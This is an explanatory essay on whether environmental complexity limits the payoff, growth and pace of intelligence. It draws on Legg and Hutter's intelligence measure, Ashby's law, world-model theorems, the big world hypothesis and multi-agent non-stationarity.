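# Does the Complexity of the World Limit Intelligence, and How Do AI Systems Change That Complexity?

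## What it would mean for the world to limit intelligence

Some researchers in AI, economics and evolutionary biology think the main limit on an agent's capabilities is the world it lives in, rather than the processors, electricity and training methods that discussions of AI capabilities usually focus on. They point to unpredictable events, other agents who respond to whatever the first one does, and experiments that take months however fast anyone thinks. A further claim is that because AI systems are now part of the world, deploying them changes the environment in which every person, firm and machine has to act.

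Financial trading is an example of both. Suppose most investors forecast share prices from past daily returns alone, while one trader has software that also uses interest rates, credit spreads, option prices and the news. The trader finds patterns that the others miss, buys before prices rise, and profits. If every investor then gets the same software, they all find the same patterns and trade on them, prices adjust almost at once, and most of the profit disappears. The trader is as clever as before but no longer has an advantage, because the other investors are now equally clever.

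*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) offers a theory of this decline. It treats an edge as regularities that one investor has the computing budget to find and the rest of the market does not. As the market's budget grows, prices come to reflect those regularities. The edge need not fall to zero because, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued earlier, nobody would have a reason to pay for research if prices already revealed everything. The trader also can't safely go back to the old methods, since everyone on the other side of each trade is now better informed. Extra intelligence earns little in the new market, and a lack of it costs more than it used to. Either fact can support the claim that the world limits intelligence, but the claim means something different in each case.

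### Agents, environments and a score for intelligence

Here, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals, such as an animal, a person, a firm or an AI system. Its environment is everything outside it that affects what it observes and what its actions achieve, including other agents. Intelligence is how well an agent reaches goals across a wide range of environments. This definition of intelligence comes almost word for word from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Legg and Hutter drew it from a survey of earlier definitions and then turned it into a formula.

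In their model an agent π and an environment μ take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation together with a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and they write V for the total that the agent can expect. The agent's intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

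Here E is the set of all such environments that a computer program can describe, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ. The score is the agent's average performance over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The score depends heavily on breadth. Legg and Hutter think that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score below a very crude program that only records which actions brought reward after which observations, because the crude program can learn at least something in almost any environment.

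Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every case. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the link between intelligence and decisions but criticize the weighting, because they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. If the actual world is one of the complex ones, success in it adds almost nothing to an agent's score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, acknowledges the related criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong way to judge systems meant to be useful in this one. The report uses the measure as a reference point and does not apply it literally.

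It is still useful for stating the question because it separates Υ, which describes an agent across all environments, from V, which describes how one agent fares in one environment. When the trader's rivals adopt the new software, the trader's Υ stays the same but V falls, because the environment μ has changed. Someone who holds that the world limits intelligence may therefore mean that V stops rising with Υ in the world as it is, or that Υ rises only in certain kinds of world.

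More intelligence stops raising V once there is no further regularity to find. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps both. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time and earns an average of 50 cents a round. No amount of further learning improves on this simple rule. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count of the results can do better than one who does not.

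### Two senses of complexity

The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This is the K in the formula above. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. Three strings, each a million binary digits long, illustrate what algorithmic complexity measures and what it leaves out.

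| String | Shortest program | What an agent can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 01010101… (a repeated pattern) | Very short: print "01" half a million times | One rule, obvious after a few digits |
| 11001001… (the digits of pi) | Short: a formula for pi and a loop | A rule for every digit, if the agent can find it |
| 10011101… (coin flips) | About as long as the string itself | Nothing that helps with the next digit |

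The coin flips are by far the most complex of the three, because there are too few short programs to produce more than a small fraction of the possible strings. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that the chance that a program can shorten a run of fair flips by c bits or more is below 2^-c. The chance of saving even 20 bits in a million flips is therefore less than one in a million. Yet an agent that studied the flips for a year would predict the next one no better than it did on the first day.

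For this reason, the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd instead proposed "effective complexity," the length of a description of a string's regularities, without its accidental detail. *Measuring complexity* (2019) explains that random systems score very low on this measure and systems with regularities at many scales score high.

Learnable structure also takes the observer into account. It consists of the regularities in an environment that an agent of a given size can find and use. Finzi and colleagues call their measure of it "epiplexity". From the models that can run within a fixed computing budget, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model and the details it fails to predict. The length of that model measures the structure, and the unpredicted details are noise to that observer.

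The digits of pi show why the budget matters. An agent that can work out a formula for pi has a rule for the whole string, while one that can only count digits and look for repeats finds roughly what it would find in the coin flips. Pi is the most instructive of the three strings for a capable agent, although its algorithmic complexity is tiny compared with that of the flips. Richer examples also lie between monotony and noise. Finzi and colleagues compare plain colour gradients, pictures of animals, and the same pictures with their pixels shuffled. A model can learn the most from the unshuffled animal pictures, while the shuffled ones are merely hard to predict.

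There can also be a great deal to learn from something with a short description. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself board games, started from the rules and a short training method, and used no human games. Training produced a large network that plays better than any person. That process adds almost no information as measured by algorithmic complexity, which is one of the puzzles that led Finzi and colleagues to their measure.

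Complex environments are not always difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with intricate links between actions and observations in which the reward is always at its maximum. An agent that could predict almost nothing there would still get the maximum reward, even if it did nothing. Complexity is therefore relevant to the question only where it affects how well an agent can achieve its goals.

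### Limits on payoff, on growth and on pace

The claim that the world limits intelligence has at least three readings, and writers often slide between them.

The limit on payoff is the claim that beyond some point more intelligence gains an agent little, because the world is too unpredictable or too hard to compute. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence made this argument in 2016. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala summarizes it as the claim that an agent in an unpredictable environment needs exponentially more resources to evaluate a fast-growing number of possibilities. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that this does not show humans are anywhere near them. The reply is sound as far as it goes. The claim could be true even if the limit were far above human ability, in which case it would make little practical difference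 for a long time.

Dominitz and Manski defend a version that does not depend on how fast uncertainty grows. They point out that some gaps in knowledge do not shrink as one collects more data of the same kind. Recent election polls in the United States commonly have response rates below 2 percent, and a larger poll with the same response rate provides no more information about the people who refuse to answer. A doctor who gives a patient treatment B never sees what treatment A would have done for that patient. Only a different kind of data or an added assumption can fill such gaps, and a conclusion that rests on an assumption is no more credible than the assumption. More reasoning does not supply the missing observations, although a cleverer agent might think of another place to look for them.

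The limit on growth is the claim that intelligence develops only as far as an environment makes it necessary and contains material to learn from. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a social version of this claim. They argue that intelligence has always grown out of social organisation and that more powerful AI will come from richer social systems. They deny that difficult habitats drove the growth of primate intelligence, but their claim is still about the environment as defined here, which includes an agent's companions and rivals.

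The limit on pace is the claim that intelligence can rise, but only as fast as experiments, data, institutions and people allow. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that if AI systems have to test new concepts against physical reality, their intelligence would grow only as fast as empirical science advances. They leave open how much this would matter.

We should expect AI systems to lower the limit on intelligence if it is a limit on payoff, but to raise it if it is a limit on growth. Suppose many AI agents join a market or a profession. Everyone already there has more to model, much of it reacting to their own moves, so a given level of intelligence achieves less. But the agents may also be harder opponents and better teachers, which would allow a higher level of intelligence to develop.

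Both can be right, because one concerns V and the other Υ. In the opening market case, for example, once everyone has adopted the software, all the investors are more capable than before, but none of them earns much from it. Noguer i Alonso describes such a "Red Queen" race, in which investors compete by adding computing power.

How strongly the two effects oppose each other depends on what the newcomers add. Pure noise lowers the payoff and contains nothing to learn. Structure just beyond an agent's abilities looks like noise to it at first, so the payoff drops immediately and any growth comes later. AI systems may also make the world simpler. If investors run similar models, each can use its own model to partly predict the others, and Noguer i Alonso treats the crowding of trading strategies in roughly this way. Such a market would be easier to model and would offer less to learn, which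 reverses both effects.

Complexity matters less for the limit on pace, which depends mainly on waiting time. Using more AI systems to analyze the result does not make a cell culture grow faster, though those systems might choose a better experiment to begin with.

### Technological limits, and what would count as evidence

All three readings differ from technological limits, which lie in the agent's own machinery, such as too few chips, too little energy, or inefficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues list several of these limits, including the possibility that today's neural networks cannot reach human-level generality at all. They also describe how fast such limits have been receding, estimating that each year hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to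 tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

A technological limit eases when such inputs grow. An environmental limit stays the same when the agent improves but the world does not change, which gives a rough test for telling the two apart. Some cases are borderline, such as a shortage of good human-written text to train on. This looks like a limit on growth, since the world has run out of material, but if developers can replace the text with simulations and data that the systems generate themselves, the shortage was largely a matter of computing power.

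The strongest evidence that the world limits the benefits of intelligence would be agents of very different design and power all reaching about the same imperfect score on a task and staying there as their computing power grows. A plateau in a single family of models would be much weaker evidence, because the models may share a flaw. Steady gains on the same task from the same data would count against such a limit, at least over the range of ability tested.

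To test the limit on growth, researchers would have to train the same learner with the same computing power in richer and poorer surroundings, then set it tasks that neither contained. If the learner from the richer surroundings did better, that would support the claim. If better hardware and algorithms produced equally large gains while the surroundings stayed poor, that would weaken it. Such evidence can be hard to interpret. AlphaZero learned games whose rules were simple and never changed, which seems to count against the claim, but its opponent was a copy of itself that improved as it did, and an opponent is part of the environment.

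If the world limits how fast intelligence can make progress, then as AI systems improve, work that a computer can check in seconds should speed up far more than work that depends on clinical trials or growing seasons. The claim would be weaker if the slow fields sped up nearly as much, whether because AI systems picked better experiments or because simulations replaced real ones.

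## Theory: what an agent can know about a world larger than itself

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety, an early mathematical result on how well an agent can cope with its environment. Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. His law concerns a regulator, an agent that sees a disturbance and picks a response to try to keep the outcome steady, as a ship's pilot does when the wind changes. The law sets a minimum on the number of different outcomes that can remain, given the number of disturbances and the number of responses.

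Suppose there are 64 disturbances, numbered 0 to 63, and 8 responses, numbered 0 to 7, and the outcome is the disturbance minus the response. The regulator can turn disturbances 0 to 7 into outcome 0 by answering each with its own number. It can likewise turn disturbances 8 to 15 into outcome 8, and so on up to outcome 56, which leaves eight outcomes. No strategy leaves fewer, because any single response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. At most eight disturbances can therefore share an outcome, one for each response, and 64 divided by 8 is 8. In bits, 6 bits of disturbance minus 3 bits of response leave at least 3 bits of outcome. Holding the outcome constant would take 64 responses.

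The arithmetic holds only if, under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A house with thick walls does not meet this condition, because many changes in the weather make no difference indoors. The law also treats every outcome as distinct, but an agent that is content with any of the eight has nothing to control. How often each disturbance occurs matters too. If disturbances 0 to 7 make up 99 percent of cases, and disturbances are equally likely within that group and within the rest, they carry only about 3.1 bits instead of 6, and a regulator with eight responses can produce outcome 0 at least 99 percent of the time. An agent can therefore be far simpler than its world and still do well, provided most of the world's variety is rare or irrelevant to its goals.

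### What a capable agent must have learned

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby tried to extend Ashby's law from responses to knowledge in a paper called *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The title became a slogan, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem proves much less than the title claims. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always give the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret the list of which response goes with each state as a model of the system, but the response may be the same for every state. For example, if keeping a boiler's valve closed is best at any pressure, a valve that has rusted shut counts as both a good regulator and a model of the boiler.

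Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a stronger result about a more demanding kind of agent. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. They also assume that the probabilities of what happens next never change. A world model here is a set of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

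The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals in a fixed order, such as the steps of a repair, and n is the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a robot may either mend a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

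$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an event happens half the time, and an agent achieves at least half of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps. The formula then gives an error of at most 0.1. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01, so even an agent that often fails must have learned a great deal if it can handle very long tasks.

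In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a door sticks. The observer can tell the agent to push the door 100 times and have it stick either at most 20 times or more than 20 times. The agent's first move commits it to one alternative, and a competent agent picks the likelier one. By raising the threshold until the choice switches, the observer can estimate how often the door sticks. This procedure works without access to the agent's internal workings, however the agent was trained, but it does require goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next moment can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

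They then tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The average error in the recovered models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that training a broadly capable agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. If the world is too open or data are too scarce to learn such a model in advance, the agent has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks. It must then learn as it goes, and the speed at which the environment responds limits how fast it can learn.

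The theorem measures failure against the best possible agent, whose own score may be poor, so it does not establish a limit on payoff. In the coin game described earlier, an agent that knows both coins are fair has a perfect world model and still wins only half the rounds. The bound is also loose for rare events. For an event that happens once in 10,000 tries, the agent that can handle 101 steps at half the best success rate may have an error of 0.002, which is twenty times the true probability, so it could know nothing about the event and still meet the theorem's conditions.

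The result also bears on the limit on growth. Some biologists attribute the evolution of advanced cognition to uncertain food supplies or complicated social lives. Richens and colleagues suggest that a lone animal with simple either-or navigation problems might need a world model just as much, if a first mistake could kill it. This shows that such problems could be enough, but not that they were the cause. The argument also assumes a fixed environment. Richens and colleagues combine the theorem with earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt to conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one, because the agent must also know what causes what. An agent would need this causal knowledge in a world that new AI systems keep changing.

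### Agents inside the world they model

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why a real agent cannot memorize every probability in its environment, even though this is possible in principle when the environment is finite. It contrasts Alexei, who acts on a world from outside, like someone playing a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Emmy must be smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. In the standard Bayesian account of learning, a reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and crosses off those that conflict with the evidence. This account fits Emmy poorly because she has no room for a complete description of even one world.

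The theory behind Legg and Hutter's score has the same difficulty. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that considers every computable environment. Genewein and colleagues explain that because no computer can run AIXI, it lies outside the class of environments it considers, and so cannot represent itself or another AIXI as part of the world. *Embedded World-Models*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the broader objection that AIXI defines rationality only by making the agent far bigger than its environment. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory allows for agents embedded among others of the same kind.

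An agent smaller than its world may still be able to know it. A short program can compute any digit of pi, and Emmy might find an equally short description of whatever matters to her. How much of the real world has such a description is disputed.

The computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued in 2024 that in many decision problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, an idea they call the big world hypothesis. The agent then can't see everything relevant or represent the right action for every situation, so it has to use approximations and keep revising them as its circumstances change. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *AI Seminar Series 2023* describes a talk in which Javed showed that algorithms that work well when a model has more than enough parameters can fail when the world is too big for the model. He recommended algorithms that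 need little computation and never stop learning. Both researchers also apply the hypothesis to simulators, and in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

Javed and Sutton argue that bigger computers won't let an agent catch up with the world, because computers and the agents that run on them are part of the world and make it more complex as computing power grows. If one firm's trading software doubles in size, and so does the software of its thousand rivals, the firm is no closer to modeling them all. This argument is persuasive for markets and for anything else in which the outcome depends on other agents, but less so elsewhere. Computers have not changed the chemistry of a battery, for example, so a bigger model of it is a better one.

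The hypothesis also changes what counts as learning well. Leung's *Learning in a Small/Big World* calculates the best way to learn with a limited memory. The best method is almost Bayesian when the world has few possible states compared with the memory, but otherwise it can involve apparent errors, such as ignoring correlations or staying overconfident. An agent in a big world may therefore look irrational because it is using a small memory efficiently. In some cases, there is a limit to how far a small agent falls short. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh cite a theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) that one simple trial-and-error learner falls short of the best unlimited agent by no more than an amount that depends on the learner's size and the environment's complexity.

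In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jeen places the big world hypothesis at one end of a scale and the "platonic representation hypothesis" at the other. Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed the platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, argue that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As evidence, they show that as networks become larger and more capable, their measures of which things are similar match more closely, even when one network was trained on images and another on text. If they are right, the world has a description compact enough for large models to approach, and further growth should bring them closer to it.

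Convergence is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because models that learn from overlapping data with similar methods may settle on the same approximation and omit the same details. The two hypotheses can also both be true, since the world's general structure might be compact while the specific facts an agent needs for a decision, such as what a particular customer will order tomorrow, are not.

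A short description may also be of little use for prediction. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram calls a process "computationally irreducible" if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to work through every step. Knowing the rule for such a process doesn't provide a shortcut. But Wolfram thinks irreducible processes contain pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and that concepts correspond to these pockets. For example, "big cats" is a useful concept because some statements hold for all big cats. On this view, a more capable agent would find more pockets but would still have to wait for everything outside them to happen.

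### An agent simulated inside its environment

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) constructs a setting in which the big world hypothesis holds for every agent, however large. It begins with an environment that can carry out any computation and in which every location follows the same local rule. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. The next colour of each cell depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Although this rule is simple, an observer has to know the colours of more cells the further ahead it predicts a cell: 9 for one step, 25 for two and 40,401 for a hundred.

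Lewandowski and colleagues then place an agent in this environment as a finite patch of the grid, with some cells for input, some for output and the rest for its internal state. It has no separate processor, because the rule that updates the grid also runs the agent. They prove that such an agent relates to its surroundings in the same way that an ordinary learning agent relates to a partially observable environment with infinitely many possible states.

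An agent of any size is limited because it is finite. It has a fixed number of internal states, so if it runs long enough without new input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself. It therefore cannot produce some sequences of behaviour, whereas the grid around it can produce anything a computer can. An agent also needs some minimum number of cells, so it cannot read or change arbitrarily small details. The grid may need several steps to carry out one step of the agent, which delays the agent's reactions.

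Much of this is built into the setting. In an infinite environment every finite agent is small, and the proof doesn't say how much being small costs. To say something about that, Lewandowski and colleagues need a measure of what an agent does with its capacity. They propose one called interactivity. Using K for algorithmic complexity as before, the interactivity of an agent over its next T steps is

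$$I_T = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour when it also has the past behaviour as input. Behaviour here includes both what the agent observes and what it does. An agent that repeats one action for ever scores about zero, since its future is simple. One whose inputs and actions are all coin flips also scores about zero, because its past is no help in describing its future. A high score requires a complicated future that the past makes predictable. An agent that recorded a million coin flips and then replayed them in order would score about a million bits.

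Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach rises with its capacity and never exceeds that capacity by more than a constant. They propose that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation, and they call this a thesis because it is speculative. The replaying agent is a reason for caution, because it would score high for doing something few people would call intelligent.

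No program can calculate K in general, so the experiments use prediction error instead. One copy of a predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and interactivity is measured by how much better the learning copy predicts. Under this measure, an agent trying to maximize interactivity does worse if it stops learning. The score is zero if the predictor stops changing, because the two copies are then identical. If the agent's policy stops changing, its behaviour becomes regular enough that even a frozen predictor can predict it well.

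The conclusion depends on the agent's goal. A thermostat in a stable climate loses nothing by not learning, and according to Genewein and colleagues, even AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. Lewandowski and colleagues have shown that an agent that always looks for something new to learn will never run out. This is relevant to the limit on growth, but it doesn't show that every agent in a big world needs to keep looking.

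Their experiment has no outside world. The agent observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and tries to act in ways that a frozen predictor would get wrong and a learning one would get right. They compared two kinds of policy network. A deep linear network has several layers, but each computes only weighted sums, so each output of the whole network is still a weighted sum of its inputs. A ReLU network also sets negative values to zero between layers, which lets it represent far more complicated functions.

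The simpler network did better. It learned to produce a drifting wave. A frozen linear predictor could follow the wave briefly, but only one that kept learning could follow it for long. Widening the network raised its interactivity slightly, and adding layers raised it a lot. The ReLU network produced no predictable pattern, and its score collapsed. In this task, then, the network that could represent more was not better able to keep adapting. But the networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that their training method is prone to instability, which could explain part of the difference. Because the result comes from one way of training small networks, it is weak evidence about whether large nonlinear ones can keep learning.

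### Why an agent cannot fully predict itself

An agent might want to predict its own future actions, but extra capacity does not remove every limit on doing so. If an agent reads a forecast of its next action before acting and then always does something else, no forecast it reads can be correct, however much computing power went into making it. Alan Turing used a similar construction in 1936 to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

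Limited memory is also a problem. An agent that used its whole memory to record its present state would have none left to work out what happens next. Lewandowski and colleagues note in their proofs that an agent can use only a fraction of its capacity to predict its own behaviour, because it also has to choose actions and update its internal state. In their experiment with no outside world, the agent completely controlled everything it observed, but its capacity still limited how much of this it could learn to predict.

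An agent could contain a full specification of itself, just as a program can print its own complete code, but it could not always run that specification faster than it runs itself. A larger computer could predict the contrary agent perfectly if it watched from outside and kept its forecast private. An agent with simple habits can also predict itself well enough for most purposes. The limit on prediction matters more when an agent's plans depend on other agents that are as large as it is and are trying to predict it.

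### Hard computational problems

Some problems are difficult even when the agent has all the relevant information. In the travelling salesman problem, an agent knows the distance between every pair of cities and wants the shortest round trip that visits them all. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips. Methods that guarantee the shortest one can become impractical as cities are added. Computer scientists have shown that thousands of other problems in scheduling, design and logic are at least as hard.

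The writer Ramez Naam has used such problems to argue that machine intelligence will not grow rapidly. If the time needed to solve a problem rises steeply with its size, a much more powerful agent can solve only slightly larger problems. Naam applied this to the design of AI itself. If the difficulty of building a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could build a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, and so about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself.

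In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern breaks the argument into steps and disputes nearly all of them. The most important objection is that hardness results usually concern the worst case for an algorithm that must always return the exact best answer, which practical problems rarely require. Programmers have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 points, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. Naam's example of a hard problem was protein folding, and Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that later predicted protein structures with high accuracy.

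An agent can also change the problem. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots, which may navigate less well than a human worker. Their owners can put barcodes on the floor so the robots can always determine their location. In Ashby's terms, the owners reduce the variety of disturbances so the robots can manage with fewer responses.

Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality. Two agents can face the same exponential growth while one runs a million times faster. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that if these problems have no fast general solution, the restriction applies to brains as much as to computers. To outperform people, a machine would only need better rules of thumb than evolution produced. Naam's calculation also holds resources fixed, although an intelligent agent may be able to acquire more. Gwern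 argues that a small advantage on a single task can have large consequences, especially if it compounds.

The worst case does matter in some situations. Gwern mentions that an adversary can slow down Quicksort, a popular sorting method, by feeding it the inputs it handles worst, and cryptographers deliberately look for problems that are hard in almost every case. Even there, Gwern notes, intelligence agencies often get around a strong cipher by stealing keys or tampering with hardware. Approximation is also less useful in chaotic systems, where a tiny error at the start soon ruins the forecast. These difficulties limit the payoff from intelligence on particular tasks, but they do not add up to a general limit on intelligence.

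Some of the bounds depend on unproven assumptions. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that any algorithm for a standard logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI produced candidate refutations of it in 2026. A refutation would remove the basis for many claims about how hard other problems must be, but it would not make the logic problem easy, because the time required could still grow very fast.

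### Fundamental limits and human ability

Genewein and colleagues collect the known limits on any future superintelligence. The claim that the world limits intelligence has three readings, and most of these limits fit one reading better than the others, although Genewein and colleagues do not sort them this way.

| Kind of limit | Examples from Genewein and colleagues | What it mainly restricts |
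|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light, the least energy needed to erase a bit, the most information a finite space can hold | The agent's own machinery |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather that nobody can simulate precisely enough | Pace |
| Physical manipulation | Building takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are unreachable | Pace and payoff |
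| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge, measurements of finite precision | Payoff |
| Computational complexity | Problems that become impractical as they grow | Payoff |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the halting problem | Payoff |

They agree with Gwern that the complexity bounds often describe the worst case and that approximate solutions often do well in practice. They also say that none of these limits makes it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular task, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the preindustrial climate. Making such a prediction from a theorem would require knowing how precise a solution the task needs and how much of the relevant structure an agent can learn, which the theorems don't specify.

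For the same reason, none of them sets a limit near human ability. Ashby's minimum falls as the regulator gains responses, and Lewandowski and colleagues' bound rises with the agent's capacity. Richens and colleagues compare an agent with the best possible one, which may be far better than any person or hardly better at all. To prove that more intelligence stops helping at about the human level, one would have to show that people already score close to the best possible on the tasks that matter. A theorem about agents in general can't show this, because it doesn't cover how well people do.

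Genewein and colleagues think AI systems, at least in groups, are unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, because developers can copy a trained system exactly, run it faster on better hardware, enlarge its memory and let thousands of copies share what each has learned. These advantages make it likely that AI systems will get closer than people to the best possible score on a task. But on a task where even the best possible forecaster would only slightly outperform a good human one, the extra capacity would gain very little.

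## Theory: how agents that adapt to one another change what must be modelled

The theorem by Richens and colleagues assumes that the probabilities in an environment never change. A delivery robot working alone in a warehouse nearly meets that condition. If other companies' robots share the aisles and keep learning, an aisle that was clear at noon last month may be blocked at noon this month because the other robots have also learned to use it then.

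Researchers usually describe a fixed environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. An agent's policy is its way of choosing actions. Since the rule stays the same whatever policy the agent follows, at least one policy is best, and the agent can look for it by trial and error.

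In a Markov game, several players act at once and the next state depends on all their actions together. A player can still treat the game as a decision process by averaging over what the others do. With two players, the probabilities that the first one sees are

$$P_{\text{seen}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \pi_2(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where b is the second player's action and π₂ is its policy. Suppose the second robot blocks the aisle 10 percent of the time and later changes its policy so that it does so 60 percent of the time. The first robot's chance of getting through falls from 90 to 40 percent, although P is the same and nobody has moved a shelf.

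If π₂ never changed, the first robot would face an ordinary decision process, with somewhat more to learn. The problem is harder when other players keep adapting. No policy is then best in itself, because each player's best policy depends on everyone else's. Game theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria, and some may be much worse for everyone than others.

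### How fast the possibilities multiply

If n agents join an environment and each has k possible behaviours, there are kⁿ combinations of behaviour. Ten agents with ten behaviours each have 10 billion. Ten newcomers with eight behaviours each could add 30 bits to the disturbance facing Ashby's regulator. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) encountered this growth in their simulations for *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. They would have needed 100 billion numbers to write down the payoffs of a game with ten players and ten actions each.

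The count often exaggerates how much an observer must learn. If the ten agents act independently, an observer can learn ten lists of ten probabilities, or 100 numbers. If the agents are interchangeable and only the totals matter, as with the number of cars on each road, the 10 billion combinations reduce to 92,378. An observer needs something like the full table only when the agents differ and the effect of one agent's action depends on what the others are doing.

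### Why results in training may not last

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers mostly train and test their systems against a world that does not respond to them. Once a system is deployed, others adapt to it, which can change the probabilities or rewards in its environment. They call this kind of change "endogenous non-stationarity". The term excludes changes caused by seasons or earthquakes, which would happen whether or not anyone deployed the system.

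They define the resulting gap as a policy's expected reward on historical data minus its expected reward in deployment. The gap can be negative. For example, if people learn to phrase their requests in ways that suit a new tool, the tool may do better in use than in testing.

They go on to define a "self-undermining" property. A policy has it when the adjustment that most improves its results on historical data makes its results in deployment worse. Write θ for how hard a system exploits some pattern, J for its reward in deployment, and πⱼ for the policy of another agent j. Then

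$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \text{direct effect} + \sum_{j} \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi_j}\,\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}$$

The direct effect is what the system would gain if nobody responded, and the sum is what it gains or loses through the responses. Suppose each extra unit of exploitation earns a trading system \$1 against today's rivals, and each unit of countermeasure the rivals add in response costs the system 50 cents. If they add one unit, the system still gains 50 cents. If they add three, it loses 50 cents, though the historical data still show a gain of \$1.

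A short proof sketch in the paper's appendix derives the property from four assumptions: the other agents respond as well as they can, their responses vary smoothly, the pattern benefits the system as long as they don't change their behaviour, and their adaptations hurt the system. If the responses are also strong enough, their combined effect outweighs the pattern's direct effect. The mathematics is sound if one also assumes that the responses move in the harmful direction, since strong responses need not be harmful. But the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. The result covers only small changes around one policy, and how often real deployments satisfy its conditions remains an open question.

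Trivedi and colleagues also argue, but do not prove, that the effect grows with capability, because a system that exploits a pattern more thoroughly gives others more reason to adapt. The claim is plausible where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in trading, but less so for a better translation tool, whose users have no reason to defeat it.

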